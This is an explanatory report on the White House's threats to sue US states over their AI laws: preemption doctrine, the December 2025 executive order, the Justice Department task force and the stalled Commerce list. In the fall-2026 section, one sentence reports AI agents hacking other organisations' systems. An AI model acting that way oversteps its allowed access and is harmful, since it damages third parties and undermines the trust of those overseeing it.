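# White House threats to sue US states over their AI laws

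## Who can make AI law in the United States

Since December 2025, President Donald Trump's administration has threatened to sue states whose artificial intelligence (AI) laws it considers too burdensome, and to withhold federal money from them. Congress and the state legislatures often legislate on the same subject, and under the Constitution federal law prevails when the two conflict. The states have passed many AI laws and Congress very few, so many of the state rules the administration dislikes do not obviously conflict with any federal law.

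A state does not need federal permission to pass AI laws. It has a general authority, called the police power, to govern for the health, safety and welfare of its residents. This power covers consumer protection, employment and public safety, so a state may regulate a hiring algorithm or a chatbot on the same basis as a hiring agency or a household appliance. Congress has no equivalent power and must base each statute on one the Constitution grants it, often the power to regulate interstate commerce. The Harvard Law Review essay *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* describes how states usually regulate a new technology first, and Congress may later replace their rules with a national standard. Consumer protection, environmental regulation and financial oversight all developed this way.

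Between 2019 and July 2025, at least 40 states enacted more than 149 significant AI laws, according to *Trump's AI Order Is More Bark than Bite* (2025), an analysis from the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that opposes the administration's approach. Both Republican and Democratic legislatures passed these laws, which cover subjects including health care, hiring and deceptive election material. Congress has enacted no comprehensive AI statute, and attempts there in 2025 to impose a moratorium, a ban of some years on state AI laws, failed. In September 2026, a group of House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to delay a recess until members had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. At the end of November, the trade publication Broadband Breakfast described a year of federal efforts to override state AI laws as "none of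 them a statute" in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### How federal law displaces state law

The Supremacy Clause, in Article VI of the Constitution, makes federal law "the supreme Law of the Land" and binds state judges to it. Under the resulting doctrine, called preemption, valid federal law displaces state law that conflicts with it or intrudes on a field it occupies. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer for members of Congress, sorts the Supreme Court's cases into express preemption and two implied kinds, field and conflict.

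In express preemption, the simplest kind, Congress writes into a statute that states may not regulate some subject. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, for instance, as now worded, bars state laws "related to a price, route, or service of an air carrier". In 1992 the Supreme Court relied on an earlier version of that clause to stop a state from enforcing guidelines on the content and format of airfare advertisements. Most litigation over such clauses is about which state laws they cover. Many statutes also contain savings clauses, which list the kinds of state law that Congress does not intend to preempt.

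Field preemption can apply without explicit wording in a statute. Courts infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate a subject because federal regulation is so thorough or the federal interest so dominant. In 2012, the Supreme Court struck down an Arizona law that made it a state crime to break a federal rule requiring foreign nationals to carry registration papers. The state law only reinforced the federal rule, but Congress had taken over the whole field of registration. The Court is wary of reaching such a drastic result too quickly, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

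Conflict preemption covers two situations. In the first, nobody could obey both the federal and the state law. In 1963 the Supreme Court gave the example of a federal rule against selling avocados with more than 7 percent oil and a state rule against selling those with less than 8 percent, which together would ban every avocado. In the second, a company could comply with both laws, but the state law would be an obstacle to what Congress set out to achieve. For example, federal safety rules once let carmakers choose among several kinds of passive restraint. In 2000 the Court threw out a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because such claims would have taken that choice away. In 2011 it allowed a similar claim about rear seatbelts, because it judged that giving carmakers a choice there had not been an important federal aim.

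As those two car cases suggest, obstacle preemption gives judges considerable discretion, and some justices distrust it for that reason. Justice Clarence Thomas rejects the doctrine because, he argues, it leads courts to strike down state laws for conflicting with purposes that appear nowhere in the federal statute's text. Justice Neil Gorsuch joined that view in 2020, but Adkins and colleagues still considered it a minority position in 2023.

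In all three kinds of preemption, the Court looks to the purpose of Congress, which it calls the "ultimate touchstone". It sometimes also starts from a presumption against preemption, under which judges should not read a federal statute as overriding the states' traditional powers unless Congress made that purpose "clear and manifest". How much the presumption will matter is hard to predict, because the Court has invoked it in some cases and not mentioned it in others. The Court also reads the Constitution as allowing Congress to regulate people and companies but not to give orders to state legislatures, so a preemption clause must give private parties a federal right or put a federal restriction on them. The airline statute meets this requirement because it in effect gives airlines a right to set fares free of state control.

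The shortage of federal AI law weakens each argument for preempting state AI laws. Express preemption requires a clause that Congress has not written. Field preemption ordinarily requires dense federal regulation, which does not exist for AI, although a lawyer could still argue that the federal interest is dominant. Conflict preemption is the most likely argument, but it too needs an existing federal rule for the state law to conflict with. For this reason, Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, a commentary for the legal research group LawAI, doubted that many of the state laws in question would be vulnerable to a preemption claim until new federal rules arrived. Bullock also pointed out that any company burdened by a plausibly preempted law could have sued already, and knew of no such suit against the best-known state AI laws at the time.

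### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. It can announce a policy and tell agencies to pursue it, but it is not a statute and cannot preempt a state law. The Supremacy Clause gives priority to federal law, which does not include a president's preferences.

The dispute centres on Executive Order 14365 (the December order), which Trump signed on December 11, 2025. Its official text, Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), gives instructions to the attorney general, the secretary of commerce, the chairmen of two regulatory commissions, White House advisers and federal agencies generally, but not to any governor or state legislature. The opening section acknowledges that the administration "must act with the Congress" to obtain a national standard. The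 closing section requires officials to carry out the order "consistent with applicable law", a stock phrase which means, among other things, that the order adds nothing to the powers those officials already had.

So federal officials cannot strike down a state AI law themselves, but they can ask a court to do it. The Justice Department must show that the state has violated a federal statute or the Constitution. As the Brennan Center stressed, inconsistency with the December order is not enough. A constitutional claim could rest on grounds other than preemption, for example freedom of speech or the limits on state interference with interstate commerce.

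A valid federal agency regulation can preempt state law just as a statute can (the airbag case turned partly on Department of Transportation rules), but an agency may regulate only where Congress has authorised it to. There is serious doubt that Congress has done so for AI. The December order told the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when its governing statute overrides certain state AI laws. Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) cites legal experts who say Congress never gave the commission authority to preempt those laws. The commission also cannot count on judges to accept its reading of the statute, because in 2024 the Supreme Court abandoned Chevron deference, the doctrine under which courts deferred to an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law.

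The federal government can also discourage a state law without invalidating it, by attaching conditions to the large grants it gives states. But the power to spend belongs to Congress. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, Congress must have authorised the condition, the condition must relate to the purpose of the grant, and its terms must be clear enough for a state to know what it is agreeing to. A president cannot add conditions that fail those tests. The December order seems to allow for these limits, since it directs the Commerce Department to withhold certain broadband funds only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law".

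The Brennan Center concluded from these limits that the order was "little more than political theater", which is somewhat overstated. Bullock was just as firm that the order preempts nothing, but thought its funding provisions could still change what states do, because a legislature that depends on federal grants may drop a bill rather than find out in court whether the threat was lawful.

### How a federal lawsuit against a state law proceeds

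To bring such a challenge, the plaintiff files a complaint in a federal district court, the lowest level of the federal court system. In it, the plaintiff identifies the state law, explains which federal statute or constitutional provision the law allegedly violates, and requests a remedy, usually a declaration that the law is invalid and an injunction, a court order that forbids officials to enforce it. The Justice Department can sue the state itself. A private company generally cannot, because states are immune from most private suits in federal court, so it sues the official in charge of enforcement, often the state attorney general.

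Filing the complaint does not suspend the law. The law firm Crowell & Moring advised clients in *Executive Order Tries to Thwart Onerous AI State Regulation* (2025) that state AI laws would probably remain in effect even if the federal government sued. A final ruling can easily take a year or more, and the law may take effect or continue to apply in the meantime.

A plaintiff can ask for a preliminary injunction, which stops enforcement of a law while the case continues. Under the Supreme Court's test in *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win the case, that it is likely to suffer irreparable harm without the injunction, that the balance of hardships tips in its favour, and that an injunction would serve the public interest. The judge often decides on written statements and a single hearing. At this stage the judge is predicting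 who will win, and may rule differently after seeing the full evidence. An injunction can also block one section of a statute and leave the others in force.

The reach of an injunction depends on who asks for it. In *Trump v. CASA* (2025), the Supreme Court held that federal courts generally may not grant more relief than the plaintiffs need. A company that sues alone to block a state AI law may therefore win protection only for itself. The federal government can ask for an order that covers everyone, because it sues to uphold federal law itself.

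Meanwhile the state will often move to dismiss, arguing that the plaintiff has no right to sue or that the complaint describes no violation even if every fact in it is true. If the case survives, the two sides gather evidence, and the judge rules on the written record (summary judgment) or after a trial. Judges can often decide preemption without a trial because it depends largely on what two laws mean, whereas a claim that a law burdens commerce depends much more on facts. The law stands if the state wins, but if the plaintiff wins, the judge can make the injunction permanent.

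The losing side can appeal to a regional court of appeals and then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case, though the Court usually declines. A party can appeal a ruling on a preliminary injunction before the final judgment. The appeals court may suspend an injunction while it considers the appeal, so a law can be blocked and then come back into force before the courts finally decide whether it is valid.

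Many disputes end before a court rules, because the state can change the law. Colorado's legislature and governor replaced the state's 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits brought against it by Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, and by the Justice Department, Broadband Breakfast reported.

### The claim that the president "blocked" state AI laws

Much of the press coverage in December 2025 skipped all of these steps. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That's Legal* (2025) criticized headlines from the New York Times, CNN, CNBC, NBC and the Guardian for reporting that Trump had blocked states from regulating AI. Mike Masnick, who wrote the article, dislikes the state laws and mostly agrees that a single federal rule would be better, but he objected that only Congress could make one. Even a specialist publication on national security law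 made the same mistake. The line under the headline of *Trump Signs Executive Order to Preempt State AI Laws* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the order as "blocking" the enactment and enforcement of state rules, while the summary below it lists only instructions to federal officials. NPR was more accurate. Its headline, which the Alabama public radio station WBHM also ran, was *Trump is trying to preempt state AI laws via an executive order*, followed by a warning that the attempt might not be legal.

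State AI laws remained in force after Trump signed the executive order on December 11, 2025. Headlines described the laws as "blocked", but that word fits a court injunction, and no judge had issued one by then. A company that stopped complying because of the headlines would have exposed itself to state penalties with no defence. ZwillGen's *Trump Executive Order Targets State AI Laws* (2025), a law firm's note to businesses published a week after the signing, told them to keep following state law until a court specifically enjoined it or Congress preempted it.

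## What the White House threatened, and when

After the December order, the administration kept warning states that it might act against their AI laws. Trump and his advisers criticised particular states in public and pressed legislators to drop bills. Trump also instructed federal officials to prepare lawsuits and funding cuts. Two of the steps below took place in court, in cases that xAI had started.

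| Date | Event | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | The White House circulates a draft order on suing states and suspending their broadband money | Draft instruction |
| December 11, 2025 | Trump signs the December order and complains about California, New York and Illinois | Instruction and public warning |
| January 9, 2026 | The Justice Department creates the AI Litigation Task Force | Instruction carried out |
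| Early March 2026 | The White House presses Republican state legislators to hold back on AI bills | Political pressure |
| April 2026 | The Justice Department joins xAI's case against Colorado's 2024 AI Act | Intervention in a company's lawsuit |
| July 2026 | The administration issues a proposal aimed at state AI laws | Federal proposal |
| August 2026 | The Justice Department backs xAI's case against a Minnesota law | Filing in a company's lawsuit |
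| September 14, 2026 | Trump calls the danger from AI a "hoax" | Statement on regulation in general |
| November 2026 | Trump accepts "guardrails" but opposes "robust regulation" | Statements on regulation in general |

### The draft order of November 2025

In November 2025, the White House circulated a draft executive order that threatened to sue states over their AI laws. Jacobs (2025) described the draft in *White House threatens states with lawsuits over AI regulation*, an article for the technology site TechSpot. Under the draft, the Justice Department would sue states that enacted AI regulations, arguing that such rules obstruct interstate commerce. A federal task force would look for state laws that conflict with free speech. The Commerce Department could suspend federal broadband funding to any state it judged to be interfering with AI development.

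The draft covered all the states but gave examples from only California and Colorado, according to Hendrix (2025) in *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*. It also repeated a common but disputed claim that state legislatures had introduced over 1,000 AI bills that threatened innovation. Trump had not yet signed the draft, so no official had to act on it.

The White House was trying to do by executive order what it had failed to get Congress to do. As Jacobs reported, a bill to override state AI laws had collapsed earlier in the year because Senate Republicans disagreed about it. Trump and his allies in Congress were still trying to put a federal AI standard into the annual defence bill, but that also failed.

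States had some reason to take the draft seriously, because Trump had used the same method against their climate laws. An executive order of April 2025 directed the Justice Department to act against state climate policies "burdening" energy development (Northey and Clark, 2025, *Trump goes to war with states over AI*). The department then sued Vermont and New York over laws meant to make energy companies pay for adapting to climate change. It also sued Hawaii and Michigan to deter them from suing the fossil fuel industry. All of these suits were still pending in December, so they were evidence only that the administration was willing to sue. In September 2025 the department had also asked the public to help it find state laws with "significant adverse effects" on the economy.

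### The signing on December 11, 2025

At the signing ceremony in the Oval Office, Trump said that AI developers needed a single source of approval. He said they "can't go to California, New York, and various other places, like Illinois". He called the Illinois governor, JB Pritzker, "a totally unreasonable person". Trump argued that if developers needed fifty separate approvals, "one hostile actor" would be enough to stop them.

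In these remarks Trump named three states as obstacles, but in the passages that Hendrix and Northey and Clark quote, he did not say that the government would sue them. The order he was signing directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws, and the commerce secretary to identify "onerous" ones and set conditions on broadband money. The order applied to states generally, and the only state law it mentioned by name was Colorado's, as Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* pointed out. Colorado was not one of the three states Trump had complained about.

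David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, said the order provided "tools to push back on the most onerous and excessive state regulations". He said states had passed over 100 of about 1,000 AI bills, and that a quarter of the bills came from California, New York and Illinois.

Sacks also promised that the administration would not push back on child safety laws, but the written exemption was narrower. The signed order requires White House advisers to leave child safety, among other subjects, to the states when they draft a bill for Congress. It does not exempt child safety laws from Justice Department lawsuits, so a state with such a law had only Sacks's promise that the department would not challenge it.

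Lawyers disagreed about what would follow. Hari Osofsky, a law professor at Northwestern University, told Northey and Clark to expect Justice Department lawsuits and state countersuits within weeks. Lyrissa Lidsky, who teaches constitutional law at the University of Florida, saw the order as a warning shot at states considering AI legislation. The Center for American Progress, a liberal policy institute that opposes the order, similarly argued that its main power was the threat itself, which could deter states from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. The wave of lawsuits Osofsky expected did not come that winter. This fits the second view better, but the lawsuits could also have been slow to prepare.

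The Justice Department created its AI Litigation Task Force on January 9, 2026, within the 30 days the order allowed. The Commerce Department had 90 days from the signing to publish its list of onerous laws. States on the list could then face lawsuits and lose certain federal grants, according to Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI framework order* (February 2026).

Until the list came out, a state could not be sure whether the threat applied to it. The law firm Baker Botts, in its client note *March 2026 federal deadlines that will reshape the AI regulatory landscape* (2026), advised companies to watch how broad the list was, how quickly the task force sued after it came out, and which states it sued first.

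### Warnings to Republican-led states in March 2026

The list was due on March 11. In the days before, the White House was also pressing legislators in Trump's own party. Axios reported that it told them states should back off AI laws in almost all cases until Congress had passed a federal framework.

The clearest case was Utah, where the White House sent a memo opposing an AI bill in the middle of the legislative session and the bill failed. Melissa McKay, policy director of the Utah advocacy group Child First Policy Center, said the memo had created enough confusion to kill the bill. McKay supported the bill, so she is not a neutral source, but the sequence of events makes her explanation plausible.

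The effect elsewhere is harder to judge. In Florida, the state Senate passed an AI bill that the Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, supported, but the House speaker, Daniel Perez, refused to bring it to a vote. Perez said he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, so he may not have needed persuading. In Ohio, Representative Thad Claggett was rewriting a bill to deny AI systems any form of legal personhood. He planned to ask the White House for its opinion only after finishing the text, and meant to continue regardless.

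Claggett was also one of 50 Republican state lawmakers who wrote to Trump that week. They said they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing lawmakers "in Utah and other states" to abandon AI legislation. The White House did not directly answer Axios' questions about the letter.

Axios did not report that anyone at the White House had told these legislators their states would be sued. The December order would not have supported such a threat yet, because it directs officials to identify existing laws, and these were only bills. A legislator could still infer that officials might add a bill to the list once it became law. Axios thought the most likely targets of the first lawsuits were the California and New York safety laws for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models.

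### The position in June 2026, and the filings around it

On June 14, six months after the signing, the Associated Press report *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026) found "no indication" that the White House had gone to court against a state AI law or withheld money from a state. The report overlooked Colorado, where the Justice Department had not started its own lawsuit but had intervened in April in xAI's suit against the state's 2024 AI Act, joining the case as a party with its own claims. Colorado was therefore the first state to face the department in court over an AI law, although the states Trump had complained about in December were California, New York and Illinois.

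By then, the White House's own tone was mild. It said in a statement to the Associated Press that it was "eager to work with partners" to enact its policy framework, in which it recommended that Congress preempt state AI laws. It had also said that it would not target state laws that prevent fraud or protect consumers and children.

Many legislators had carried on regardless. Justine Gluck, policy director of the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit with members from industry, academia and civic groups, said that state lawmakers had introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, and that Republicans were among the sponsors. In Illinois, a bill requiring independent audits of large AI developers had passed almost unanimously and was waiting for Pritzker's signature. Its sponsor, state senator Mary Edly-Allen, dismissed the federal threat, saying Illinois was "pretty independent". The threat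 may still have deterred some legislators, since there might have been more bills, or stricter ones, without it. The Associated Press reported that state lawmakers had moved from broad AI bills to narrower ones, but attributed this to earlier vetoes and objections from governors worried about the industry's development.

In July, the administration issued a proposal targeting state AI laws on ideological grounds. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) reports that the proposal singled out Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed.

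In August the Justice Department again took xAI's side in court, filing in support of the company's challenge to Minnesota's ban on AI tools that make fake nude images of people (Constantin, 2026, *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*). xAI had started that case too, so the filing was not a new federal lawsuit. The department's position is hard to reconcile with the White House's assurance about consumer protection, since the ban looks very much like a law to protect the public.

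### The record for September 2026

No new White House threat to sue states over their AI laws has come to light for September 2026. The overview of the month in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) contains none, though such a threat would have belonged there. It covers the argument over whether to slow development of the most powerful AI systems, the voluntary safety accord that Trump and AI executives signed on September 29, and the Republican senators who blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills. It also describes states acting on their own, including Florida, which was trying to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. An official could still have made a threat in a letter or speech that the national press did not pick up.

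States were therefore still facing the threat from the previous December. The order's instruction to challenge their laws has no end date, and the Justice Department could sue without a new announcement. TechSpot's report "White House threatens states with lawsuits over AI regulation" describes the draft of November 2025, although its headline reads like news of a further threat.

The White House had an obvious occasion to renew the threat on September 30, when California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a group of AI laws. One prohibits employers from relying on AI alone when they discipline or dismiss someone, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). Earlier in September, Newsom had signed a law requiring operators to assess the risks of AI chatbots before release. "We have to do a lot more in the absence of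 federal leadership," Newsom told reporters. He did not rule out calling legislators back for a special session on AI. The Associated Press's coverage of the signing, published by ABC News as *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), reported no federal threat in response.

Newsom and Trump's public dispute that week was about terminology. On September 29, Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in federal usage, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Newsom responded the next day by ordering state agencies to keep the old term.

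### Trump's statements on regulation in fall 2026

Trump made his most combative statements of the autumn in a series of social media posts on September 14. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk had been calling for more government oversight of AI after several incidents in which AI agents hacked other organisations' systems. Trump called the idea that AI would take over the world or destroy humanity a "HOAX" and described himself as the "Hoax Buster". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed that there was a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres, and that only China was happy about it. The Associated Press reported the posts in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (ABC News, 2026).

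Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, called the posts a sharp escalation of the administration's existing opposition to AI regulation. Trump criticized Democrats, whom he accused of stoking the panic, and the heads of AI companies. He asked why business leaders would request rules that could bankrupt them. Later that day he repeated the argument by phone to technology executives and investors in Los Angeles, and told them that "the robots will not be taking over". The posts and remarks in these two reports do not mention state laws or lawsuits, though state legislators could reasonably assume that a president who wanted no guardrails at all would not welcome theirs.

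Two weeks later, Trump was less dismissive. He hosted the signing of the September 29 accord, in which AI companies promised safety controls and outside evaluation, and he praised their "tremendous self-policing". Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that the one-page text also referred vaguely to future "laws or regulations", which left room for stricter federal rules later. Trump still vowed that day not to "stifle" the technology.

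In early November, Trump went a little further, saying "I don't mind guardrails" as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). On November 19, he told foreign leaders that the "bad elements" of AI needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", as Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026).

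Between September and November, Trump's public views changed more on whether AI was dangerous than on whether governments should regulate it. His quoted remarks from November do not single out the states, but they give a state with a demanding AI law little reassurance, because he could accept some guardrails and still want only the federal government to set them.

In early November, the Justice Department also announced a new AI task force. It is separate from the AI Litigation Task Force of January 2026, which is responsible for challenging state AI laws. The new group coordinates the department's criminal and civil enforcement involving AI and is its main link to the White House's "Super Intelligence Force", according to *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse* (Dille, 2026).

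## The December 2025 executive order and its instruments

The December order takes up three pages of the Federal Register. Sections 1 and 2 give its reasons and policy, sections 3 to 8 assign tasks to federal officials, and section 9 contains standard legal terms. Two of the tasks went to the chairmen of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees broadcasting and telecommunications, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC).

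| Section | Official responsible | Deadline | Required output | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Attorney general | January 10, 2026 | A task force to challenge state AI laws | The attorney general created it on January 9 |
| 4 | Secretary of commerce | March 11, 2026 | The Commerce list of onerous state AI laws | Still missing on June 22, with no sign of it since |
| 5(a) | Secretary of commerce, through the department's telecommunications agency | March 11, 2026 | A notice denying some broadband money to states on the list | The agency postponed its guidance and later published only part of it |
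| 5(b) | Every agency with discretionary grants | None | A decision on whether to attach AI conditions to them | Agencies do not have to publish anything |
| 6 | FCC chairman | 90 days after the list | A proceeding on a federal disclosure standard | The FCC was still waiting for the list in June |
| 7 | FTC chairman | March 11, 2026 | A policy statement on AI and deception | The FTC issued a proposed version on July 1 |
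| 8 | Two White House advisers | None | A recommendation for federal legislation | The White House published four pages in March |

Two of the order's instruments could not work as designed without the Commerce list. The broadband restriction applies only to states on the list, and the FCC's deadline runs from the day the list comes out. The Justice Department did not need the list and went to court without it.

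### The policy that state laws are supposed to fit

Section 2 of the order, a single sentence, commits the United States to keeping its "global AI dominance" through a "minimally burdensome national policy framework". The task force is supposed to challenge state laws "inconsistent with" this policy, and the commerce secretary is supposed to identify onerous ones that "conflict with" it.

This test is very loose, and in practice the officials in charge decide whether a state law conflicts with the policy. The order does not define "onerous" or "minimally burdensome". It does not define a state AI law either, so it is unclear whether an ordinary consumer protection statute would count when a state applies it to a chatbot. The national framework that state laws are supposed to fit does not yet exist, and until it does, section 1 directs the administration to act against the "most onerous and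 excessive" state laws.

The complaints in section 1 are a better guide to what those officials had in mind. Trump objected that fifty sets of rules make compliance hard, particularly for start-ups. He also said that states increasingly make companies build "ideological bias" into their models, and gave Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination as the example. He argued that if a model's accurate results differed between protected groups, its developer might have to falsify them to comply with the law. Finally, he complained that some states regulate conduct outside their borders.

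The complaint about fifty sets of rules would apply to any state AI law, however mild. The complaints about bias and about regulating beyond state borders concern particular laws and are closer to claims a government lawyer could bring.

### The AI Litigation Task Force

The attorney general set up the task force one day before the 30-day deadline, in a memorandum to all department employees. Much of the memorandum, the Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), quotes the December order, but it also names the task force's membership. The attorney general or a designee is chair, and the associate attorney general, the department's third-ranking official, is vice chair. The other members come from the Civil Division, which handles much of the government's non-criminal litigation, and from the offices of the deputy attorney general, the associate attorney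 general and the solicitor general, who argues the government's cases in the Supreme Court.

The attorney general can add others. Baker Botts' *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* interprets this membership as a sign that the department would treat these cases as significant constitutional matters rather than routine regulatory disputes. The solicitor general's inclusion supports that interpretation, since that office usually becomes closely involved only on appeal. But the memorandum does not specify a budget or the number of lawyers, so it is weak evidence of how many lawsuits the department was planning.

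The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. The memorandum repeats the order's three grounds for a challenge: the law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, existing federal regulations preempt it, or it is "otherwise unlawful". Any claim based on freedom of speech would have to fall under the third, catch-all ground, because section 3 of the order does not mention speech. In the order, "otherwise unlawful" is followed by "in the Attorney General's judgment". Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) quotes those words in its summary for clients, but the memorandum omits them. The omission makes little difference, because the attorney general's judgment determines only whether to sue.

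The task force is supposed to choose laws that are inconsistent with the president's policy, though that inconsistency alone would not win a case. It must also consult four White House advisers "from time to time" about which state laws to challenge: the special adviser for AI and crypto, the president's assistants for science and technology and for economic policy, and the White House counsel. This gives the White House a regular part in choosing targets, though the attorney general decides whether to sue.

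### What the Commerce list was meant to contain

Section 4 gave the commerce secretary 90 days to publish an evaluation of existing state AI laws, after consulting the same four advisers. The evaluation had to identify onerous laws that conflict with the policy, as well as laws that the department thought it should refer to the task force. The two groups did not have to match, so the department could call a law onerous without recommending a lawsuit. The label alone would put some of the state's broadband money at risk.

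The order required the list to include, at a minimum, any law that requires AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and any law that may force AI developers, or the businesses that use their systems, to disclose information in a way that violates the First Amendment or another part of the Constitution. The first category echoes the complaint about Colorado in section 1. The second could cover the California and New York laws that make frontier developers publish safety information. The secretary could also name state laws that promote innovation.

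In a letter to the department, posted on the website of Rep. Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, House members described its job as judging state laws by their impact on interstate commerce and their consistency with the First Amendment. Section 4 does not mention interstate commerce, although the department could refer a law to the task force on that ground. The House members also noted that general laws already protect consumers from many of the risks of AI, a common argument against AI-specific laws.

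### Whether the list ever appeared

The Commerce Department missed its March 11, 2026, deadline. Six weeks later, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that the department had neither published the list nor issued its broadband rules, and that the FTC's statement was also late. A White House official promised more progress in the weeks and months ahead. The department did not respond to Axios' questions.

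On May 26, the law firm K&L Gates' review *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) described the evaluation as stalled. On June 22, Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, wrote in a commentary for the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) that the department had "yet to publish" it. No published list has come to light since. A list would almost certainly have been noticed, because it would have set the FCC's deadline running and made clear where every affected state and company stood.

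The list therefore named no laws, at least in public. But according to AI Law Wiki's *News Commerce Dept State AI Laws Assessment 2026*, the department published the assessment on March 11 and identified two laws as onerous, the Colorado AI Act and SB 53, California's transparency law for frontier developers. That cannot be right, since Axios, K&L Gates and Jung all reported the document missing well after that date. The claim may be easy to believe because both laws were plausible candidates.

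Observers can only guess why the department did not publish the list. Axios pointed out that agencies had little time to write new policies that would survive in court. Matthew Ferraro, a partner at Crowell & Moring, told the outlet that the administration was "still very much trying to find its footing" on AI regulation. Jung thought the administration had changed its strategy and was relying on Congress. The list would also have been politically awkward because Republican-led states have passed AI laws too, and the department would have had to include them or explain why similar laws were onerous only in Democratic states.

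### From list to injunction

If everything had gone to plan, the Commerce Department would have identified a state law and referred it to the task force. The task force would have consulted the White House advisers and decided whether to sue. Government lawyers would then have filed a complaint in federal court and asked for an injunction. Because state laws stay in force until a judge grants an injunction, Reed Smith's *Practical Impact of President Trump's New Executive Order Curbing State AI Laws* called the order's near-term effect "procedural, not substantive".

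Before the March deadline, Baker Botts thought the task force had not yet sued anyone because the Commerce Department was supposed to identify laws for referral first. That was a sensible reading of the administration's plan, but the Justice Department can sue without a referral. Section 3 lets the task force challenge state AI laws "including, if appropriate," those that the Commerce Department identifies, so the department's list is one possible source of targets. The attorney general's memorandum does not mention the Commerce Department.

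The attorney general's power to sue a state does not come from the December order. The Justice Department was suing states over laws it considered invalid long before, including in the Arizona registration case of 2012. A state also could not easily object that the administration had skipped a step, such as a referral from the Commerce Department, because under section 9 the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

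In April 2026, about six weeks after the missed deadline, the department intervened in xAI's case against Colorado's AI Act, although no list existed. But Colorado's law was the only one the president had named in the order, so a referral would have added little.

A referral might still have helped the department, because government lawyers could have used the public explanation that came with it, setting out what was wrong with the law, in their complaint. They would still have had to prove their case. Jung also stressed that a lawsuit can address only one law at a time and may be long and complex, and he expected the department to find it harder to bring its own cases than to join a company's.

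### Broadband money and other grants

The order has two funding provisions, and only the first, Section 5(a), depends on the list. It covers the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a federal fund of about $42 billion for internet access. The Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) runs the program. NTIA had to issue a notice by March 11 making states with listed laws ineligible for "non-deployment funds". These are the funds left over once a state has paid for building networks.

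The order also required NTIA to describe in the notice how a fragmented set of state AI rules threatens BEAD's networks and its mission of universal internet access. This looks like preparation for a court case, because a condition on a federal grant has to relate to the grant's purpose, and the connection between a hiring algorithm law and rural broadband is not obvious.

NTIA's head, Arielle Roth, announced on March 6 that the guidance on about $21 billion in non-deployment funding would be late because the agency was still reviewing comments, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). NTIA later published a notice that put some of that money towards homes and businesses that still had no service and had missed the previous year's bidding. A spokesperson said guidance on other uses would follow once the agency knew how much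 this extra round would cost. Broadband Breakfast's *More Non-Deployment Guidance Not Coming Soon, NTIA Says* reported that this could take months, with up to 97 days to settle the eligible locations, 90 for bidding and 90 more after that.

Section 5(b) is broader and has received less attention. It requires every federal agency to review its discretionary grants, whose recipients the agency chooses, and determine whether it may attach conditions about state AI laws. To receive a grant, a state without a conflicting law would have to refrain from enacting one, and a state that already had one would have to sign a binding agreement not to enforce it while the grant lasted.

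An agency can attach these conditions without waiting for the Commerce Department. They can cover any AI law that conflicts with the order's policy, including one that the task force has challenged in court. Once the Justice Department has filed a complaint, an agency could therefore ask the state to stop enforcing the law as a condition of a grant, before any judge has considered whether the law is valid. Whether such a condition would be lawful depends on the statute behind each grant. The order sets no deadline for the agencies' review and does not require them to publish the results, so their progress is hard to judge from outside.

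### The tasks of the FCC and the FTC

Section 6 requires the FCC chairman only to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a national reporting and disclosure rule for AI developers. The rule would preempt conflicting state laws. If the Commerce list had come out on time, the chairman would have had until June 9, 2026, to open the proceeding, but the delay left the commission "in limbo", according to Jung.

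The order left the FCC free to decide against a federal standard, but it gave the FTC less room. Section 7 required the FTC chairman to issue a policy statement on how the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices applies to AI models. The statement had to explain when that ban preempts state laws requiring changes to a model's truthful outputs, which presupposed that it preempts at least some state laws.

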